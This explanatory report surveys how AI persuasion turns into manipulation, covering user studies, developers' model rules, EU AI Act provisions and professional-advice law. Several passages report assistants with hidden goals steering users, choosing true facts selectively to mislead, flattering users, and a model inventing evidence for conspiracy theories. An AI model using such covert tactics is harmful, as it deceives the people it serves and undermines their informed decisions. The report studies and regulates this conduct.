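This doesn't show that harmful goals make an assistant more persuasive. Shen and colleagues point out that people may already have agreed with the prosocial statements, which would leave little room for their views to change. But the prosocial assistants are useful for comparing the tests. They hid their purpose and could exploit emotions to achieve it, so a test based on hidden influence would probably count them as manipulative, whereas a tier based on outcomes would exclude them.

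The researchers also tried existing methods for detecting manipulation, but none correlated well with how much people's beliefs had changed. Language models asked to predict this change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.4, but their predictions still left most of the variation unexplained.

If manipulation works largely because its goal is hidden, exposing that goal should weaken the effect. Smith, Eslami and colleagues tested this experimentally in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026). All 488 participants asked for advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden goal. For about half of them, a notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked the replies that used manipulative tactics. Users could open a label to see the suspicious words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the incentive behind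 it.

People moved 15.3 points towards the assistant's goal without labels and 3.3 points with them. The labels lowered people's trust in the assistant's intentions more than their stated willingness to act on its advice. Users confronted the assistant about its motives in only 4.6% of their messages and showed no resistance at all in 40.5%.

The experiment's design limits what a regulator can conclude from it. Every assistant in the experiment was manipulative, so Smith and colleagues couldn't test whether similar labels would put people off good advice. Some participants may also have reported less change because they had just read that the chatbot was manipulating them.

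The other is that the labels came from the assistant's own plan. Before each reply, it had to state which tactic and incentive it would use, and the interface showed this to the user. A real manipulator wouldn't disclose its plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier barely agreed with either. The experiment is good evidence that accurate disclosure can protect people, but outsiders don't yet have a reliable way to produce such labels.

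A company knows what instructions it gave its assistant, so it can disclose that "this assistant earns a commission on the products it recommends" without anyone having to classify a sentence as flattery. But that notice would be much less detailed than the labels in the experiment and might protect people less. In the search experiments described earlier, a warning banner reduced the effect of biased rankings by less than half.

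### What developers tell their models

Developers have written their own rules on influence. Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that sets out how Claude should behave and why. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its equivalent, the Model Spec, around five values that include faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

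Under both documents, models should respect the user's reasoning, but Anthropic's is more specific about method. Claude shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency, and should appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. This combines the first philosophical test with something like Noggle's. OpenAI instead describes a goal, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

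Anthropic's rule of thumb on **disclosure** is that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. OpenAI wants its models to be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are unsure of. Neither rule requires an assistant to tell every user who chose its goals. Under Anthropic's constitution, for instance, Claude can keep a business's instructions confidential, but the business can't have Claude manipulate users against their interests through tactics such as false urgency.

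Anthropic and OpenAI have similar rules on balance. Claude should by default give balanced information on contested questions and use neutral language. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which describes an earlier version of the Spec, says that models should avoid steering users with an agenda and be objective by default. But OpenAI says users and developers can override most of the Spec's guidelines, and Anthropic lets businesses adjust Claude's even-handedness. A retailer could therefore have an assistant discuss only the retailer's own products without obviously breaking either company's rules.

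Anthropic also says that Claude generally shouldn't volunteer **its own view** on divisive issues such as abortion, and can decline to share one if asked. This reticence is meant for questions where informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if the answer is unwelcome. It should therefore correct the student with the coin directly and give the voter a fair account of both candidates. OpenAI's default of objectivity is similar. Its earlier Spec also asked models to offer critical feedback where appropriate, so objectivity didn't mean agreeing with the user.

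These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, but a model may not follow them. Claude Opus 4.6 came out after the constitution, yet it argued effectively for conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues allowed it to invent evidence.

The rules may also give little help with difficult cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that in many of the added examples, several considerations already settle the answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when the answer is unclear.

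### True facts, chosen to mislead

The hardest case for all these approaches is an assistant that says only true things in a calm tone but leaves out whatever would weaken its argument. A reviewer looking for the eight cues would find none of them.

Suppose a user asks whether an investment fund suits them and initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. Ten facts are relevant, five in favour and five against. For simplicity, assume that the facts are independent, and that each favourable fact doubles the odds that the fund is suitable and each unfavourable one halves them.

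- After hearing all ten facts, the user has odds of 1 × 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1, which is still a 50% chance.
- After hearing only the five favourable facts, the user has odds of 1 × 2⁵ = 32 to 1, which is a 97% chance.

The user has calculated correctly from every fact they heard. Their only mistake was to assume the assistant had given them a fair sample. If they had known there were ten facts and that the assistant would report only the favourable ones, they could have worked out that the other five were unfavourable and stayed at 50%.

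Something like this may have happened in the DeepMind study. The model with only a covert goal was told not to deceive anyone, and more than 90% of its policy replies contained none of the eight cues. It still changed more minds on policy than the one-sided cards did. Participants rated these conversations 3.7 out of 5 on average for being balanced and objective, although the model was secretly arguing for one side. The study doesn't isolate the effect of selecting facts, because some replies contained cues and the instruction not to deceive doesn't guarantee that every claim was true. The truthful arguments for conspiracy theories in the previous section are another example.

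The philosophical tests give different answers here. If manipulation has to bypass reasoning, the assistant did not manipulate the user, because it relied on the user to reason well. Noggle's test would count the omission as manipulation if someone intended the user to form a mistaken view of the evidence. A test based on hidden influence would probably count it too, if trusting an apparently neutral adviser counts as a vulnerability.

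Developers' written rules do better than the list of cues. Anthropic's constitution forbids Claude from intentionally creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as ways a model might steer users. Enforcing these rules is harder, because a transcript doesn't show what the assistant could have said instead.

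One test for manipulation is whether the belief changes when the missing facts are added. In the example, the user's estimate would fall from 97% to 50%, so the user's confidence came almost entirely from the selection of facts. The coin tutor also leaves out a great deal about probability, but a student who learned all of it would still put the chance of tails at 50%. The test therefore helps identify which omissions matter. It requires a reasonably complete list of relevant facts, which is easier to assemble for an investment fund than for an election.

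An auditor could also change who benefits, by asking about the same two funds several times, first with instructions from the company that sells one and then with instructions from its competitor. If the assistant mentions high fees only when they belong to the other company's fund, the sponsor is affecting which facts it mentions. The auditor doesn't need a complete list of facts or a theory of manipulation for this. But the comparison would miss a slant that appears under both sets of instructions, such as a general tendency to favor risky funds.

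Disclosure helps only partly. A user who knows the seller built the assistant has reason to be sceptical, but doesn't know which facts it left out. The user in the example could work out the right answer only because they knew how many facts there were. Still, it seems wrong to call open advocacy manipulation just because it is one-sided. A student practising for a debate may want the best case for one side, and people expect a lawyer to argue for a client. Selecting facts to favour one side is much harder to defend when the assistant presents itself as an impartial adviser.

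An assistant can mislead a user through what it includes and leaves out, for example by repeating the slant of its sources or taking the user's side in a quarrel. If nobody is trying to steer the user, calling this manipulation would stretch the word, but the user can end up just as misinformed. A rule that covers only manipulation would therefore leave these cases to tests of accuracy and completeness.

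## How laws define unacceptable influence

The EU has banned some manipulation by AI, although philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some practices, places heavy duties on high-risk systems and only transparency duties on some others, and leaves the rest alone. Influence on people matters most in the first two categories. Article 5 bans certain manipulative and exploitative systems, and Annex III lists systems meant to sway elections as high-risk. Neither provision depends on how much anyone's beliefs change.

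### The ban on manipulation, condition by condition

Article 5(1)(a) covers companies that supply an AI system and organisations that use one. A breach can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The main guide to the article, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), isn't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly, partly because the fines are high. The ban applies only if all of the conditions below are met.

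The EU AI Act's ban applies only if the system uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice, and the European Parliament pushed to add the other two, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The addition matters for assistants because they mostly work through text that people can read, rather than through subliminal cues.

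Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses in a way that undermines free choice. The European Commission says the ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, so a companion chatbot that guilt-trips a user could fall under it even if the user recognizes the tactic.

The Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative" doesn't require that a human intended the manipulation. It also covers a system that learned to manipulate from its training data, or because human raters rewarded manipulative replies. The Act can therefore apply to the sales assistant whose maker kept whatever replies sold the most, which is a hard case for definitions based on intention. But the European Commission exempts "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. It doesn't explain how to tell incidental manipulation from learned manipulation,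 so in practice the exemption may depend largely on the precautions.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. Taken literally, this definition could include every hallucination, which is a falsehood that a model produces unintentionally. The European Commission says hallucinations may fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users about the system's limits and built in safeguards, and if nobody intends or uses the system for sensitive areas such as health, education or elections. The last condition is hard for general assistants to meet because many people use them for tutoring and medical advice.

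The technique must also have "the objective, or the effect" of **materially distorting behaviour**. A likely effect is enough, even if the company did not intend it. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot built to encourage healthy habits. If the chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and pushes them to exercise without rest or water, and someone could foreseeably have a heart attack, the ban applies despite the company's good intentions. The company's failure to take precautions is part of the case against it.

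The condition requires a change in behaviour, so a change in belief alone doesn't meet it. The guidelines count damage to how people form opinions as part of the distortion, but the person must also take a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Most of the persuasion experiments measured only ratings on a scale. Signing a petition or giving away part of a bonus is closer to the kind of decision the article requires.

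The AI must cause the distortion by **appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision**. This condition separates teaching from manipulation. A student who learns that coin tosses are independent may stop placing certain bets, but the lesson has made the student better at deciding. The European Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI might be affecting one's behaviour. It also cites a consumer-law judgment that accurate information can mislead if presented in a distorting way. An assistant that mentions only the five facts in a fund's favour could therefore meet this condition without lying.

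The changed decision must also cause **significant harm**, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and its severity, duration and reversibility matter, as do the number of people affected and how vulnerable they are. Bruises generally don't qualify, and neither does the discomfort of smokers whom a therapeutic chatbot steers towards quitting with subliminal techniques. The European Commission treats the chatbot example as lawful because the health benefits outweigh the discomfort. Article 5 permits manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm, whereas the DeepMind researchers hold that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails.

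Finally, there must be a plausible **causal link** from the technique through the decision to the harm. Providers aren't responsible for outside factors they couldn't reasonably foresee, such as a user becoming depressed because of events in their life. This condition will probably be hardest to apply to psychological harm, because when someone in crisis has talked to a chatbot for weeks, an investigator has to separate the chatbot's effect from everything else that was going wrong.

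### What counts as lawful persuasion

The European Commission considers persuasion lawful when it is open about the system's purpose, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to weigh it and choose freely. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Consent can also make a technique acceptable when it would otherwise seem objectionable. For example, a language course may use subliminal cues if learners know about them and agree. Advertising isn't manipulative in itself, even when AI personalises it.

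According to the guidelines, persuasion also tends to benefit both sides, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. One-sided benefit is a useful warning sign but a poor test. A campaign that honestly wins someone's vote may be the only one to gain, and a chatbot that manipulates people into quitting smoking may benefit them more than anyone else.

Many cases fall between this description of lawful persuasion and the ban. An assistant that conceals its sponsor and recommends a slightly worse pair of headphones doesn't fit the description, because it isn't open about its aims, but Article 5(1)(a) doesn't ban it because it doesn't cause significant harm.

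### People the law treats as vulnerable

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". An authority still has to show material distortion of behaviour and likely significant harm, but it doesn't have to show a manipulative technique or an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that people with these vulnerabilities already have a limited ability to protect themselves. Harm that most adults could tolerate may be significant for a child.

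One of its examples is a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Another is a therapeutic chatbot that exploits users with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. The article also protects people in extreme poverty, minorities, migrants and people with too much debt.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, which covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, doesn't protect people merely because they are lonely. The European Commission reasons that anyone can be lonely, so loneliness isn't a specific social or economic situation. Companion chatbots are especially well placed to exploit loneliness. If one exploits a lonely 16-year-old, the case falls under Article 5(1)(b) because of the user's age. If the user is 40, an authority has to use Article 5(1)(a) and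 prove both that the chatbot used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique and that this appreciably impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision.

### The average consumer and the personalised message

To decide whether someone's behaviour has been distorted, the European Commission draws on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 EU law against misleading and aggressive selling. Under that law, an authority considers whether a practice would be likely to change the purchasing decision of an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. The authority doesn't have to prove that anybody made a bad purchase. It relies on judgement rather than statistics, so a seller need not have misled any fixed share of people. In 2024 the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even this consumer's decisions.

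A test based on the average customer suits an advertisement that everyone sees, but it works less well for an assistant that says something different to each person. Suppose an insurer's assistant has 25 scare stories, and each would frighten a different four out of every hundred customers into buying. An authority that judged each story separately by its effect on the average customer might approve all 25. But if the assistant can match each customer with the story that works on them, it could frighten all hundred into buying.

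For Article 5, the guidelines use the average member of the group that the system affects, but let authorities examine the effect on particular individuals when messages are highly personalised. In principle, this covers effects that a test based on the average person would miss. But authorities then need the actual conversations and some evidence about the people in them, and a provider can't fully check its compliance in advance by testing on a typical user.

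So far the problem may be more legal than practical, since personalisation made models only slightly more persuasive, if at all, in the experiments described earlier. But an assistant that someone has used for years would have much more information about them than those models had about the participants.

Consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, so it also covers influence that the AI Act's ban doesn't. The seller of the slightly worse headphones could be breaking consumer law. But it applies only to businesses dealing with consumers, so it wouldn't help a voter.

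### Systems meant to influence elections

Point 8(b) of Annex III of the EU AI Act makes an AI system high-risk if it is intended to influence an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It exempts systems whose output people aren't directly exposed to, such as tools for organising a campaign. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "voting behaviour" to include whether people vote at all. They also stress that political persuasion is legitimate. A high-risk system may operate, but its provider has to assess its risks and meet requirements such as those on data quality and human oversight.

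The table shows how the draft would classify some examples.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that argues with voters for a party's candidate | Yes | Changing votes is its purpose |
| AI that decides who sees which political advertisement | Yes | It aims to influence potential voters |
| AI quiz that matches voters with the closest party | Yes | Its recommendations can steer people |
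| Tool that drafts slogans for party staff to review and send | No | It only helps to prepare material |
| Tool that schedules rallies | No | It falls under the exception for logistics |
| Tool that checks the tone of campaign texts people have written | Possibly exempt | It only improves finished human work |
| Neutral chatbot run for an election authority | No | It informs people about voting |
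| Feed that recommends political posts among many others | No | Any influence is incidental |

Whether a system counts as high-risk doesn't depend on whether it actually changes any votes. An even-handed quiz is high-risk, but a feed that shifts opinion by accident isn't. BallotBot, a chatbot that answered questions using California's official voter guide, would probably not count as high-risk if an election authority ran it.

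Excluding the slogan-writing tool is harder to justify. In the 2025 experiments, a short message written by GPT-4.5 moved opinions roughly two-thirds as far as a conversation with it did. The message is no less persuasive when a staff member sends it, though the staff member might hold back a false one.

### Why most general assistants fall outside

Authorities look for a system's intended purpose in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Companies don't market ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as ways to win elections, so point 8(b) doesn't cover them merely because they could change a vote. The European Commission's draft also excludes general-purpose systems with enough safeguards, such as a chatbot that says it can't give voting advice or one that provides only neutral, factual information about elections.

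Under another part of the draft, however, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the provider's marketing encouraged them. On this reading, a general assistant stays outside the high-risk category only if its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses.

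The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* concludes that a chatbot without safeguards on election questions could count as a voter advice tool. The paper supports this but criticizes the draft guidelines for making the point hard to find and leaving its scope unclear. It expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

Most general assistants will probably stay outside the high-risk category, because users rarely ask for a voting recommendation and a provider loses little by declining to give one. But many useful questions are close to voting advice. Someone might ask which candidate's tax plan would leave a nurse with two children better off, and a factual answer could easily decide that person's vote. The draft's example of objective information about candidates is a link to their official websites, so a cautious provider might send the link and leave the user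 to work out the answer.

### The dates now in force

The AI Act's high-risk rules for elections were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026), six days before the original date. The dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

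| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including those on manipulation and exploitation |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including elections |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates |

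Until December 2027, a party can therefore use a persuasive chatbot without meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation and separate EU rules on political advertising already apply.

### Influence and freedom of thought

The definition of unacceptable influence matters especially in human-rights law because international law treats the inner freedom to think as absolute. Governments may restrict speech for good enough reasons, but nothing can justify interfering with this freedom. If all influence on thought counted as interference, every lesson and newspaper would violate it.

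In a 2021 report to the UN General Assembly, Ahmed Shaheed, then the Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, described freedom of thought as having four parts: people needn't reveal their thoughts, nobody may punish them for their thoughts, nobody may impermissibly alter their thoughts, and governments should foster conditions in which people can think freely. The limit on altering thoughts depends on what "impermissibly" means. Shaheed suggested considering whether the person consented, whether someone concealed the influence, how unequal the two sides' power was, and whether harm resulted.

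The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. In a 2019 declaration, its Committee of Ministers warned that finely personalised persuasion by algorithms could affect people's ability to form opinions and decide independently. The Committee called for public debate on where permissible persuasion ends and unacceptable manipulation begins. It suggested that manipulation might be subliminal, exploit vulnerabilities or biases, or encroach on the independence and authenticity of someone's decisions.

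Neither document binds governments as a treaty would or sets a threshold that an inspector could apply. But under both, influence can be wrong for reasons other than the harm it causes. If a campaign hides its role in a chatbot, the concealment counts against it whether or not the voter is worse off. Under Article 5, an authority would still have to find significant harm.

### Rules for human-like chatbots

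China's draft rules on human-like AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025, define unacceptable influence more broadly than the EU does. The draft would ban providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. It would also ban them from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A provider could break these rules without causing significant harm. Because the rules are so broad, an official would have to decide which decisions are unreasonable.

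New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, and California's in January 2026. Both define which products they cover, but not when encouraging attachment becomes manipulation. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, for instance by remembering past conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings. California's covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs, which is potentially much broader because people can turn to a general assistant for company even if its maker didn't design it for that. Both laws also require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

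### An ordinary conversation under the EU conditions

Suppose a user has €8,000 in savings earning 2% interest and owes €5,000 on a credit card charging 20%. They ask an assistant what to do and say they would rather keep the savings. The assistant points out that the debt costs €1,000 a year, while the same amount in savings earns €100. It adds that paying off the card would leave only €3,000 for emergencies. The user pays off the card.

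| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone supplies or uses an AI system | A company offers the assistant to the public | Yes |
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Correct sums and a relevant warning | No |
| Materially distorted behaviour | The user's decision changed, but for good reasons | No |
| Impaired ability to decide | The user understands the choice better than before | No |
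| Significant harm | The user is about €900 a year better off | No |
| Causal link to the harm | There is no harm to trace | No |

The conversation doesn't use a technique that the EU AI Act prohibits, so there is no need to assess how far the user's opinion moved. It also isn't high-risk under point 8(b) of Annex III, because it has nothing to do with voting.

Now suppose the assistant also says that withdrawing the savings is free, when the bank charges €150. This false statement may have affected the decision. Whether it counts as a deceptive technique depends on the provider's warnings and safeguards, but the example does not meet the legal definition of unacceptable influence either way, because losing €150 is unlikely to be a significant harm for someone with thousands in savings.

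The ban would apply only if the conversation were quite different. For example, all the ban's conditions would plausibly hold if the assistant had a hidden incentive to sell an expensive loan, falsely claimed that the offer ended at midnight, and left the user thousands of euros worse off. If the user was already over-indebted and the assistant exploited that, Article 5(1)(b) might apply as well.

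### The harmful influence that drops out too

The harm condition also excludes small losses to many people. If an assistant secretly steers a million customers to a product that costs €30 more than an equally good one, they lose €30 million in total. The European Commission says that the number of people affected is relevant, but that the effect on individuals must always be significant. A €30 loss rarely is, so consumer law is better suited to this case.

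Flattery is another gap in these laws. An assistant that hears one side of a quarrel and agrees that the user's partner is to blame may help end the relationship. If the company never wanted the assistant to flatter users and has tried to reduce it, the flattery may count as incidental. It would also be hard to prove that the flattery contributed to the breakup, since the couple were already quarrelling.

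These laws do not cover false beliefs that lead to no harmful decision. If a chatbot makes someone more confident that the moon landings were staged, that person is worse informed but may never act on the belief.

Covert political influence by a general assistant can fall outside both EU provisions. Article 5 doesn't depend on a product's stated purpose, so a secret instruction to favour one party could count as a manipulative objective. But Article 5 requires significant harm, and a vote cast on slanted information is hard to describe as a physical, psychological or financial injury. Point 8(b) requires no harm, but it depends on the purpose the provider declares, and a company that secretly slants its answers won't declare that purpose. The draft's rule on broadly marketed systems might cover the assistant if it had no election safeguards, but might not if the assistant declined to recommend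 a party while slanting its answers about the economy. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or the rules on professional advice cover some of the remaining cases.

The 2026 amendment's new ban on AI-generated intimate images is drafted differently. The European Union explains in the regulation's introductory text that a provider is responsible if it intends its system to make such images, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and the provider hasn't taken reasonable safety measures. A similar rule for elections would make a provider guard against foreseeable slant, whatever its advertising said. That rule would be much harder to enforce, because a slanted answer about a candidate may consist entirely of true sentences, while an inspector can usually recognise a forbidden image by looking at it.

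## How finance, medicine and law separate information from advice

Governments regulated professional advice long before they regulated AI, and they don't try to cover everything that might change someone's mind. Financial regulators mainly look for a recommendation to a particular person. The US medical regulator considers whether a doctor can check the reasons behind a program's recommendation. English courts look for both a relationship of trust and a transaction that needs explaining.

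### Personal recommendations in the EU

A business in the EU generally needs authorisation to give investment advice, and it must make sure that its recommendations suit the client. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explains how to recognise such advice in ESMA's *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023), which isn't binding. A communication counts as investment advice only if it passes five tests:

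1. It recommends something, openly or by implication.
2. The recommendation is to buy, sell, hold or otherwise deal in a particular financial instrument, such as a share or a fund.
3. The adviser presents it as suitable for the person or bases it on their circumstances.
4. It doesn't go exclusively to the public.
5. The person receives it as an actual or potential investor, or as an investor's agent.

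Suppose someone five years from retirement asks what to do with €30,000. Telling them that share prices usually fluctuate more than bond prices is information. Telling them that bonds would suit them better is generic advice, which normally falls outside the definition of investment advice because it doesn't name a particular investment. Telling them that a named bond fund would suit them is investment advice. The choice between shares and bonds may affect their retirement more than the choice between two bond funds, but only a recommendation about the funds meets the definition.

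A recommendation can also be implicit. A comparison website can usually let customers filter investments by features they care about without giving advice, because the customers decide what matters. But if the website highlights one product with the words "people like you tend to buy this product", it may be giving advice, even though it has only stated a fact about other customers. If a firm tells a client that a product suits their needs, a disclaimer is unlikely to prevent that from counting as advice. ESMA considers how a reasonable observer would understand the communication, so a recommendation can count as advice even if the firm knows the product is unsuitable.

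Firms that don't want to give advice therefore have to control what their employees tell clients. ESMA says these employees shouldn't give their own views on whether a product suits a client. An employee who sees a client about to make a poor choice then has a reason to keep quiet.

### Newsletters in the US

The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires investment advisers to register, but it excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications "of regular or general circulation". After the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's company, Lowe kept selling newsletters that contained investment advice. An appeals court held that the Act made no distinction between personal and impersonal advice, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1985. According to MTSU's *Lowe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the SEC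 couldn't use the Act to stop a periodical simply because its authors weren't registered.

The Investment Advisers Act covers an adviser who tells a client to buy a share after discussing their savings, but not a newsletter that gives every subscriber the same tip. This exclusion is for regular publications, and Casebriefs' *Lowe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* notes that it doesn't protect one-off "tips" or "touts".

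Regulating only personal advice does little about conflicts of interest. A newsletter publisher can buy a share, recommend it to thousands of readers and sell once their purchases have raised the price. This practice, called scalping, harms readers whether or not the recommendation is tailored to them. The *Lowe* decision made it harder for the SEC to use the Investment Advisers Act against it. Separate EU rules require people who recommend investments to the public to disclose any relationships that would impair their objectivity.

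### Britain's advice gap

UK firms can explain investments in general terms, which the industry calls guidance, but they need permission to recommend a particular investment to a particular person. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) estimates in *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025) that the markets for advice and guidance underserve about 23 million people. Sheldon Mills, who reviewed AI in retail finance for the FCA, reports in *The Mills Review* (2026) that only 9% of consumers use traditional advice and that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts.

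These figures don't show how much of the gap is due to firms' fear of giving advice. Individual advice is also expensive, and some people don't want it. But the FCA evidently thinks the rules are part of the problem, since it has created a category between guidance and full advice.

Since 6 April 2026, firms with permission have been able to offer "targeted support", suggestions designed for groups of people with common characteristics. For example, a bank might suggest a particular kind of fund to customers who have a lot of cash and no investments. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA Near-Final Rules On New Targeted Support* explains that firms don't have to assess whether a suggestion suits each individual, but still have general duties to consumers. They also need reasonable grounds to think the suggestion will leave people better off than no support would, according to Purkess (2025), in *FCA confirms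 introduction of targeted support from spring 2026*.

General-purpose chatbots remain outside these rules, even when they give answers that a bank would be wary of giving. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA considers these chatbots outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside it. The solicitor Gareth Fatchett disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), though he accepts that there are "genuine legal complications".

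Many users don't know whether the financial information they get from AI is regulated. In an FCA survey of 666 investors and potential investors aged 18 to 40, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that it is. In a larger survey, only 40% correctly said that they would have no formal recourse after taking investment advice from a general-purpose tool. The FCA has asked AI companies for clear disclaimers, which might correct the misunderstanding but wouldn't make a bad recommendation safer.

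The FCA may still change where it draws the line. According to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, Mills recommended that the FCA examine general-purpose models within three to six months and then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to extend regulation or make no change. In October, an FCA official said that it wouldn't advocate new legislation (Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026)). But Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that AI products which arrange borrowing, payments or investments for consumers could already need regulation. An assistant might therefore be allowed to recommend a fund to a consumer without being allowed to buy it for them.

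A rule that covers only advice would miss some harmful answers. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* describes tests in which ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot told users they could put £25,000 into an ISA, a tax-free savings account, when the limit was £20,000. This false statement of fact could mislead someone who never asked for a recommendation.

### Whether a doctor can check the software

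The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law excludes certain programs that help health professionals make decisions from this regulation if they meet four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets those conditions. The program must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines. It must support professionals' judgement without replacing it. It must also let them independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

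Two of the FDA's examples show how much the last condition matters. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient. The first ranks cancer drugs, gives the doctor the full studies, identifies those that best match the patient and adds warnings from the drugs' labels. The FDA doesn't treat it as a device. The second ranks treatments for depression but doesn't provide the full studies, identify the closest matches or add the warnings, so the FDA treats it as a device. Its ranking might be just as good, but the doctor can't easily check it without that information.

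A program's reasons for its advice are of little use to a doctor who has no time to read them. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart problems from familiar measurements, but it would enforce them against one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. The agency cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which is worse when they are in a hurry. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision becomes time-critical.

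The FDA's earlier line between regulated and unregulated software discouraged clear answers. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, unregulated software could offer a list of recommendations but not just one. If only one antibiotic was appropriate, a developer would presumably have had to add worse options or accept regulation. The FDA's 2022 guidance met a backlash, and Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy accused the agency of departing from the law. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against a program for giving one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

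The exclusion doesn't cover software that recommends treatments to patients. Such software counts as a device no matter how well it explains its recommendations, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some lower-risk products. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance deals only with software for professionals.

### Trust, and transactions that need explaining

English courts can undo a gift, loan or other transaction if someone agreed to it because of another person's undue influence. In the leading case, *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered eight disputes about wives who had used their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls observed that people constantly try to influence one another's decisions, and that the law limits only the means they may use.

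A person who complains of undue influence normally has to prove it. The burden of producing evidence shifts to the other party if the person trusted that party with their affairs or had come under that party's power, and if the relationship doesn't readily explain the transaction. The law presumes influence in some relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, but the transaction must still call for an explanation before the burden shifts.

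Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to presume that a child's Christmas present to a parent resulted from undue influence. He contrasted this with an 1881 case in which a father with money problems persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their inheritance to pay his mortgage debts. The father didn't appear in court to explain himself, and the children won. Independent advice for the children would have helped his case but might not have been enough, because people can fully understand an agreement and still make it under someone's influence.

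If one partner guarantees the other's debts for nothing in return, the bank must take set steps before lending to make sure the guarantor understands the risk. It doesn't normally have to do this for a joint loan, since both partners stand to benefit.

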